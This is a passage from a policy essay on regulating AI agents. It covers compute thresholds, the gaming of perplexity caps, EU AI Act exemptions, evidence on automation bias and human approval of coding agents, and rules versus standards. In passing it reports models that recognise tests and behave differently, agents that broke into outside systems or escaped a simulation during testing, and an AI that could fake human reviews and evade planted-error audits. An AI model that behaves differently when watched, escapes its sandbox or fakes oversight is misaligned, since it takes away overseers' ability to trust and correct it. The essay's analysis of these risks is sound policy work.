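One way to keep a capable model under a compute threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the small model has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training takes 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about an eighth of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Under the EU AI Act's recitals, computation spent on generating synthetic training data also counts. If Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model generated a trillion of those tokens, at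 about two operations per parameter per token, that would add 0.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> is still only a fifth of the threshold, because it excludes the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations used to train the Llama model.

New York's legislature anticipated this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a covered model if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million.

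Developers can also use more computation when the model is in use. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem at length before they answer. On many reasoning tests, using about 100 times as much computation per question raises a model's score from around 20 percent to around 80. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most laws on advanced AI assumed that ability comes from larger training runs, at a time when companies were turning to computation during use instead. The hiring firm could give its agent ten times longer to think about each application and get better rankings from the same model. The extra computation would not count toward any training threshold, and the developer might not know about it.

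The third route is to modify a model later. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Llama model, that is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the hiring firm fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens of old applications, it would use about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup>, roughly a fifty-thousandth of that. The Commission deliberately set the figure high to spare small firms, so a company that stays below it is doing what the guidelines allow. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold only when a developer applies them to its own earlier model or builds on another developer's, and the totals are often small.

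The biggest gap may come from ordinary progress in training methods. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California and New York, and some with far fewer. The models below the threshold included some that had advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish said an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face fell outside regulation because of reliance on this threshold.

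The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, and a reply points out that the company's largest models could still be above the threshold. That matters in California, where a single model above the threshold makes its developer subject to the law. But the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models that are themselves above it, so a company can be subject to the law while many of its products are exempt from that duty.

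This is not evasion either. Anthropic made the models more efficiently, which it had strong commercial reasons to do, and then published a fact it could have kept secret. Since June it has asked for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most rivals. California's law also requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change the definition, although only the legislature can change it.

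### The argument over perplexity

If compute is a poor stand-in for ability, a regulator could try to measure ability directly. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a way to do this, and Anthropic's chief scientist responded within days that developers could easily game it.

The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>,

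perplexity = exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values are better for both measures.

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that much of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and published OpenAI's own figures as a start. On 30 November, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.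 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The measure is appealing because it sums up broad ability in one number and does not max out as ordinary tests do. Developers can also take it before the second stage of training, when reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

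That last advantage is also the main weakness, because loss measured before the second stage can't reflect anything the model learns in it (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on an index Anthropic compiles from many tests. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, gives the figures.

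| OpenAI model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Ability score (higher means more able) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

Even without any cheating, a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

A cap on a model's loss would also be easy to cheat. Kaplan lists changes that make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product, such as altering how training winds down, adding a second training goal or measuring the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making these changes. Making a model look weak on a broad index of the finished model's abilities is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the one it has. Kaplan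 also worries that a cap would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, where one badly designed exercise can teach a model bad habits.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming such a limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give the first Z in the test passage a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would catch that at once, but subtler cases are harder to judge. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at a time for sound technical reasons and get a worse score as a side effect. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support a limit because they expect outsiders to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard over time.

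Kaplan works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but his criticism does not depend on trusting Anthropic, since the table uses OpenAI's own losses and Larsen and colleagues reached a similar view two days earlier. No company has yet adopted the limit he criticizes, so his argument shows that the measure could be gamed, not that anyone has done so. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of a finished model's ability, how well it can escape monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He would also have outside evaluators work inside the companies. This approach would be harder to game, but also harder to write concisely into law.

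Tests of finished models can also mislead, because some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in use. Volkswagen deliberately built this behaviour into about 11 million diesel cars, using software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust until it ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and a regulator of AI agents would similarly need to observe them at work.

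### Two exits in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts hiring systems on its list of high-risk uses, but Article 6(3) lets some of them off. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the result
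- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must record its reasons before it sells the system and show them to the authorities if they ask.

The hiring agent can't use this exception in its present form. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, and ranking 1,000 applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. But the vendor could split the product in two. One tool would read each application and put the person's licence, qualifications and years of experience into columns, which looks like a narrow procedural task. An ordinary spreadsheet would then add up points using a formula the firm wrote, and reject the bottom 950. The spreadsheet would probably not be an AI system, because people set all its rules.

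The applicants would gain a little because anyone could inspect the formula, but they would not get the human oversight that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If authorities learn that the product exists, they can reclassify it and fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the law. This kind of evasion is only a possibility for now, because the duties for hiring systems do not start until December 2027.

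The second way out of the Act is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exclusion means the Act does not cover such tests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission nevertheless planned formal investigations of both companies.

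The same article says that "testing in real world conditions" is not excluded. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If an agent that was meant to stay in a simulation breaks into a real company, its developer can therefore reply that it was never running such a trial, even though the agent affected the real world. On that reading, a company that plans a careful trial with real users has duties under the Act, while one whose agent escapes a simulation does not. The drafters can hardly have intended this, but the wording permits that reading.

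Both companies were testing their models, as a regulator would want, and neither appears to have called its work research to escape the law. The exclusion also has limits. It ends when a model goes on the market, so it doesn't cover tests after release. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen well before release.

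The lawyers' argument is strongest for models that a company has not released, which can be its most capable. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best unreleased model in November scored 186.3 on its ability index, while the best model it sold scored 179.4.

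## Whether required human functions are performed in practice

If the hiring firm can't avoid the review law, it has to have a recruiter check the 950 rejections. The review can still fail the applicants in two ways. The firm may give the recruiter too little time, no power to overrule the agent or no reason to check carefully. Or the recruiter may have enough time, authority and motivation, try hard and still miss the agent's mistakes. Lawmakers can address a lack of time or authority by requiring firms to provide more. If recruiters still miss mistakes when they try hard, the law has to change the task or rely on another safeguard.

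Journalists and courts have documented reviewers who never had a chance to review. Experiments have more to say about reviewers who try and fail.

### Denials signed in batches

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the insurer Cigna used a program called PXDX to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it. If a test or treatment wasn't on the list, the program sent the claim to a Cigna doctor for denial, and the doctor signed without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

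Company records showed more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. At three minutes a claim, it would have taken 6,050 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. The doctors signed denials in batches, so the average doesn't mean that anyone looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds.

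These doctors were qualified to read a medical file, but Cigna gave them no reason to. It sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their PXDX cases. The former executive who developed the system said manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna also expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. In 2014, it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would let it turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

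Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews came after treatment, so nobody lost care. Patients sued in California that July, as Crooks and Liars (2023) reported, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed.

The records show how quickly the doctors signed denials, but not how many denials were wrong. In one wrong denial, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his medical records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The second doctor apparently had the medical records, so in this case opening the file did not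 prevent a wrong decision.

### Foreclosure affidavits

American mortgage companies did much the same thing without AI. In roughly half the states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone who knows the loan records. After the 2008 financial crisis, lenders needed so many affidavits that they assigned small teams to sign them. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. If he did nothing else in a 160-hour month, he had less than a minute for each. He admitted he had not verified the facts he swore to.

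GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other abuses. Many of the borrowers were behind on their payments, so an honest check would often have led to the same result. But the court required a sworn statement because it had no other way to tell those cases from the rest.

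What the press called "robo-signing" came to light because homeowners' lawyers could question the signers under oath. By contrast, a rejected job applicant has no hearing where they can ask the recruiter how long the review took.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Better working conditions would solve the problem only if people could then do the job. The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight, because they follow bad advice from software and override good advice. Green also thought the policies did some harm, because an agency could use a faulty algorithm, point to the person overseeing it as a safeguard, and blame that person when something went wrong.

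Green argued that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, not that it should remove the people. The public could then review the case. Lawmakers, by contrast, usually require oversight and assume that it works.

Green wrote about government algorithms, such as those that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Later experiments cover hiring, medicine and AI agents, and their results are more mixed.

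### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the hiring case, in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview, or 48 seconds a résumé. The main candidates were about equally qualified, and the researchers signalled their race through names and club memberships. Participants made some choices without AI, some with even-handed recommendations and some with recommendations that favoured one racial group.

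In one experiment, people working with a biased AI made less fair choices than people working alone. Without AI, or with unbiased advice, participants selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured a group, they favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. They resisted a little in the most extreme version because the AI recommended only one group. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed them in some conditions.

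The candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up little by following the AI. The experiment therefore shows how people choose between similar candidates, and they might resist the AI more if it rejected someone who was obviously better. When participants first took an inexpensive test of their unconscious associations between race and status, they selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job up to 13 percent more often.

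The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment in 2023 on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, but this group was as likely to follow the generic AI as the second group was to follow the fair one.

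This may have been a failure of incentives as much as of judgement. Participants in the hiring task earned more if the person they chose did well at arithmetic, and the generic AI predicted performance slightly more accurately on the researchers' measure (91 percent against 85). In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software. A duty to review rejections does little to stop discrimination if recruiters think their employer wants them to accept the agent's answer.

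The warning in this experiment had much the same purpose as the EU AI Act's requirement on automation bias, but people still followed the AI.

### When the advice is simply wrong

Medical experiments are easier to interpret because the cases have right answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

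Training in AI did not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Some doctors received AI advice containing errors, and others received error-free advice. DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry, lists 44 participants. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent and the others scored about 14 points lower. The newsletter attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

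The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. If the hiring firm's recruiter can approve a rejection with one click but must write a reason to overrule it, the requirement looks like careful record-keeping but discourages the recruiter from overruling the agent. The law should require that approving and overruling take the same effort.

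### Where oversight worked better

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without evidence of the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. This suggests that a recruiter with real vacancies to fill might be less prone to the bias than a paid volunteer, although the radiologists were also experts on a familiar task.

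Doctors in ordinary practice may also be less suggestible than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the physicians were probably not copying the AI's assessments. The comparison doesn't test whether they would have caught a mistake.

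Military training might help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their training may be the reason, but cadets also differ from the public in other ways.

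*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the clearest case of oversight helping with an agent. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

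The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and let 94.1 percent of the necessary actions through. They prevented about four of the seven unwanted actions that the scripted assistant would have carried out without a supervisor. They spent 142 seconds on the whole day, or roughly eight seconds an action, which was often enough because each request described in plain language what the assistant was about to do. The true result may be better, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved and many travellers would welcome.

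Another 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach, though the comparison is slightly weakened because Yan added some of these participants after random assignment had ended. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. If a law has people set an agent's authority in advance, as Singapore's framework recommends, many of them may put the decision off.

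### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers have supervised AI agents for longer than most people have, and Anthropic has published figures on how they use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the version these figures cover requires the user's approval before each action.

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, ending when it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from checking each step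 to watching and stepping in. The Decoder reads the same data as showing that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubles but experienced users still let about 91 percent of turns run without interrupting.

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than checking safety. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest.

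Approval is only part of how programmers supervise agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that practitioners set limits beforehand, follow the work as it happens or check the result afterwards, depending on the risk, their trust in the tool and how much time they have. If a law counted only approvals as supervision, a programmer who let the agent run and then read every line it wrote would not count as supervising it.

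Human approval looks like a weak check in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, in which researchers replaced one ordinary request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

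An automated check blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. It missed six of the 143 that people caught, so having a person work alongside it would have raised the total to 89.6 percent. Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers knew they were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Programmers protecting their own work would probably do better, but they would have to do much better to match the automated check. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

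Skipping or skimming approvals has consequences outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do, and a few had both problems. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and reading the request more carefully wouldn't reveal what that code does.

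Sometimes the danger comes only from several requests combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. If the hiring agent asks to export the applicant list on Monday and to send a file to a supplier on Thursday, the recruiter may approve both without realising that 1,000 people's details have left the firm. A law that requires approval of each action would not catch this unless the agent also had to show the recruiter the earlier requests.

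### What a high approval rate can mean

Like a low override rate, a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers aren't reading the requests. Suppose three in every 100 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would refuse exactly those three. A reviewer who refused three at random would have the same approval rate but let nearly all the bad requests through. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

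The planted commands are therefore much stronger evidence than the approval rate. The same users' responses to plans are also somewhat stronger evidence. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Many of those rejections may be matters of taste, but they show that programmers read some of what the agent shows them. Programmers can judge a plan by what they want done, which they already know, but judging a permission request often means working out whether a line of code is safe, which takes longer and is usually a waste of time.

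Asking people to approve more actions can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. In its model, the second system can let more harm through, because reviewing routine requests leaves the person less attention for a dangerous one. The paper simulates a reviewer who tires and doesn't study real ones, but its result fits the fall from 17 to 5 percent. Lawmakers who require more approvals as a precaution may therefore make reviewers less likely to stop dangerous actions.

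### One recruiter and eight hours

Suppose the firm gives its recruiter one eight-hour day to check the agent's ranking of 1,000 applicants. Without breaks, the recruiter has 28.8 seconds for each applicant. As in the earlier example, the agent has wrongly rejected 48 of the 950.

How many of the 48 mistakes the recruiter finds depends on which files they open. Suppose the recruiter recognises 20 percent of mistakes when they spend half a minute on each file and 80 percent when they spend three minutes, and that half of the mistakes are among the 160 rejected applicants closest to the cut-off. These figures are invented for illustration.

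| What the recruiter reads | Time for each file | Wrongful rejections in the pile | Number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 1,000 applications** | 29 seconds | 48 | About 10 |
| **The 950 rejections only** | 30 seconds | 48 | About 10 |
| **A random 160 of the rejections** | 3 minutes | About 8 | About 6 |
| **The 160 rejections nearest the cut-off** | 3 minutes | 24 | About 19 |

Reading only the rejections saves the recruiter almost no work, because nearly everybody is rejected. It also hides any preference for men, because detecting one requires comparing the people the agent invited with those it rejected.

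Rushed reading of all 1,000 files catches more mistakes than the careful random sample, as long as the rushed recruiter spots more than about 13 percent of them. If tiredness lowered that rate to 5 percent, as it did for the testers late in their sessions, the rushed reading would catch only two or three mistakes, fewer than the sample.

But the firm can use a random sample to estimate the total. Six mistakes in 160 files suggest about 36 among all 950, and probably more, since the recruiter will have missed some. The firm has good reason to hold the emails and reread the remaining files. A sampling rule would have to require this. Otherwise, the firm could correct those six mistakes and reject everyone else.

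Reading the files near the cut-off catches the most mistakes in this example because I assumed that half of them are there. It could still miss the nurse whose CV lost its second page, since the agent might have ranked her 900th. The firm could spend most of the day reading files near the cut-off and an hour or two on files chosen at random from the rest.

### Tests of a genuine review

American laboratories that check cervical smears for cancer have worked under limits of this kind for decades. Congress passed a law in 1988 after reports that overworked technicians were missing cancers. The rules under it let a technician examine at most 100 slides a day, over no less than eight hours, which is an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. The laboratory must also re-examine at least a tenth of the cases its technicians cleared. An inspector can check both requirements without deciding whether anyone's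 attention was "meaningful".

A law on hiring agents could borrow these limits and add others. Firms could game all of them to some degree.

| Test | What an inspector learns | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted errors** | The share of known mistakes that the recruiter catches | Make the planted files obvious, or tell recruiters when to expect them |
| **Override records** | How often the recruiter overrules the agent, and why | Set a quota, so that recruiters overrule a few borderline cases whatever the merits |
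| **Minimum time** | Whether the file was open long enough to read | Open 20 files at once and leave them on the screen |
| **Workload limit** | How many decisions each recruiter makes in a day | Count a batch of 50 as one decision, or sign reviews in the names of idle colleagues |
| **Second reading of a sample** | Whether someone who hasn't seen the first decision agrees with it | Pick the easy files, or hire a second reader who never objects |

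Planted errors are the best of these because they measure whether the recruiter catches mistakes, while the others mostly measure effort. Airports already do something similar, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An audit doesn't need many planted errors. If an auditor hides 20 well-qualified fictional applicants among the rejections, a recruiter who catches 80 percent of mistakes has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least 12 of them, while one who catches 20 percent has about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

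The auditor should write the test files, since the firm would be tempted to make them easy. Even then, the test covers only the mistakes the auditor thought to plant. A recruiter may learn to spot a fictional nurse with 20 years' experience who was wrongly rejected, but still miss a real nurse whose experience is listed under an unfamiliar job title.

Time and workload limits are cruder but harder to dispute. Any sensible daily cap would have prevented Cigna's doctor from signing 121,000 denials, whatever the company said about the quality of the reviews. But such limits treat every file alike. A recruiter needs only a few seconds to see that an applicant lacks a required licence, and a three-minute minimum would waste the rest of the time. A daily cap handles this better because it lets the recruiter spend the saved minutes on a harder file.

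A recruiter could also pass several of these tests by getting another AI to do the work. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. A second agent could open each file for three minutes, write 950 different reasons and overrule the first agent a plausible number of times, and it might also catch most of the planted errors.

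If it did, the applicants might be better off than with a tired recruiter, but the firm would still have broken the review law. Supporters of required human functions have to decide how much that matters. A lawmaker who mainly wants fewer wrongful rejections could set a minimum share of planted errors that must be caught, and let the firm meet it with people, software or both. But one who thinks a person should consider each applicant before a firm rejects them can't substitute the software's score for that, however good it is, and has to accept the expense of the recruiter's time.

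## Which approach adapts better as agents change

An auditor who plants fictional nurses' CVs among the rejections is testing for mistakes that today's hiring agents make. Next year's agents may read every CV correctly but make other mistakes that these tests miss. Lawmakers will then have to rewrite any law that lists the test files. A law that requires only "adequate testing" won't need rewriting, but every firm will have to work out what is adequate. Lawmakers face this trade-off whether they define autonomy or require a human function.

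### Writing costs and application costs

Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule costs more to write because lawmakers have to investigate the activity and settle the answer in advance. A standard costs less to write but more to apply, because each firm has to predict a court's decision and the court then has to make it. The choice therefore depends largely on how often the question comes up. Working out a speed limit is worthwhile because it applies to millions of drivers, but few activities that happen twice a decade would justify detailed rules.

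Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 each time. For n cases,

rule = 100 + n

standard = 20 + 5n

The standard is cheaper than the rule up to 20 cases, where both cost 120, and the rule is cheaper after that. A firm asking its lawyer what to do counts as a case, even if nobody goes to court, so a law that affects many businesses will quickly exceed 20 cases.

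Now suppose the activity keeps changing, so that lawmakers must rewrite the rule at full cost, while the standard lasts ten years without amendment.

| | Ten-year cost at 10 cases a year | Ten-year cost at 100 cases a year | Cases a year at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule written once in ten years** | 200 | 1,100 | 2 |
| **Rule rewritten every five years** | 300 | 1,200 | 4.5 |
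| **Rule rewritten every two years** | 600 | 1,500 | 12 |
| **Rule rewritten every year** | 1,100 | 2,000 | 24.5 |
| **Standard** | 520 | 5,020 | |

At 10 cases a year, the rule costs less than a standard if it lasts five years, but more if it lasts only two. At 100 cases a year, it costs less even if lawmakers rewrite it annually. Rapid change alone therefore doesn't justify a vague law. Firms reject job applicants often, so a detailed rule for agents that make hiring decisions could be worth rewriting every year. Mergers are much rarer, so a standard would make more sense for agents that negotiate them.

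This depends on lawmakers rewriting the rule. Suppose they don't, and the old rule gives the wrong answer in one case in ten, at a cost of 50 each time. The average cost of applying it rises from 1 to 6, which is more than the standard's 5. This assumes that courts applying the standard make no mistakes, which favors the standard. But one in ten may be too low, since firms will seek out the cases where the old rule fails, as Weisbach warned about tax.

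Revising a rule should often cost less than writing it from scratch, though. If each annual revision costs 30, the rule breaks even at 8.75 cases a year, down from 24.5. A legislature that sets up an inexpensive revision process can therefore justify making more of its rules exact.

### Thirty-one standards for nursing homes

In Kaplow's model, rules are easier to apply. The Australian scholar John Braithwaite disputes this for complicated, changing activities. His paper *Making tax law more certain* accepts that rules give certainty in simple, stable fields. In complicated, changing fields, he would have the legislature enact binding principles and write rules only as examples of how to apply them. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would prevail.

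A hiring law of this kind might say that nobody may lose a chance of a job unless their application is considered fairly. It could give the example that three minutes is normally enough for a standard form. If a recruiter opened 20 files at once for three minutes, the firm could not rely on the example, because nobody had considered the applications. When agents changed, lawmakers could replace the example and keep the principle. The scheme depends on judges accepting it, and Braithwaite recognises that they may go back to putting rules first.

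The best evidence for his view comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, including that staff respect residents' dignity and that residents have a "homelike environment". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) write in *The Politics of Legalism* that they expected inspectors to disagree about what these meant. They had an experienced nurse rate each of 50 homes while a government team inspected it separately. Before comparing notes, the nurse and the team gave the same rating for "homelike environment", on a three-point scale, in 88 percent of homes. The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

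American inspectors worked with much more precise rules. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal rules, and most inspectors had over a thousand to check once they included their state's. In a Wisconsin study, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart, cited 437 violations and agreed on 8 percent of them. In Tennessee, a second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited. In another American study, teams that visited at the same time agreed on 58 percent of violations.

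Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched inspectors in both countries and concluded that nobody could keep a thousand rules in mind. American inspectors formed a general impression of a home and then looked for a rule to cite, and one said they used about 10 percent of the rules repeatedly. One team found food problems so serious that it wanted a dietician to examine them two weeks later, and for that reason it passed the home on every dietary rule. Legislators had added rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but inspectors gained discretion because they could choose which rule to apply.

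The gap between the two countries is large, but the studies measured agreement in different ways, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The number of rules may also matter more than their precision. Kaplow separates how complex a law is from when its content is decided, and 31 precise rules might have worked as well as 31 broad standards. Nursing homes were also not changing as fast as AI agents are, so the study is better evidence about complicated activities than about changing ones. Finally, 93 percent of Australia's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, and a regulator of hiring agents would have to build a similar understanding among many thousands of employers.

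### Who benefits from a vague duty

American consumer groups wanted more precise nursing-home rules because they thought vague ones were unenforceable. The homes also wanted more precise rules, because one home could fail a standard that a similar home had passed. The legal scholar Julia Black describes a related criticism of regulation by principles, that firms cannot predict what regulators will do and may face penalties for conduct that seemed acceptable at the time.

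Vague duties also tend to favour firms with good lawyers. If a legal opinion on what "meaningful review" requires costs £10,000, an employer filling 500 jobs a year pays £20 a job, while one filling two pays £5,000 a job. The small employer will probably guess, and may do more than the law requires or copy whatever its software vendor recommends. Detailed rules can have the same effect, as when small American businesses missed out on partnership tax treatment, but a short, exact rule costs any firm little to interpret.

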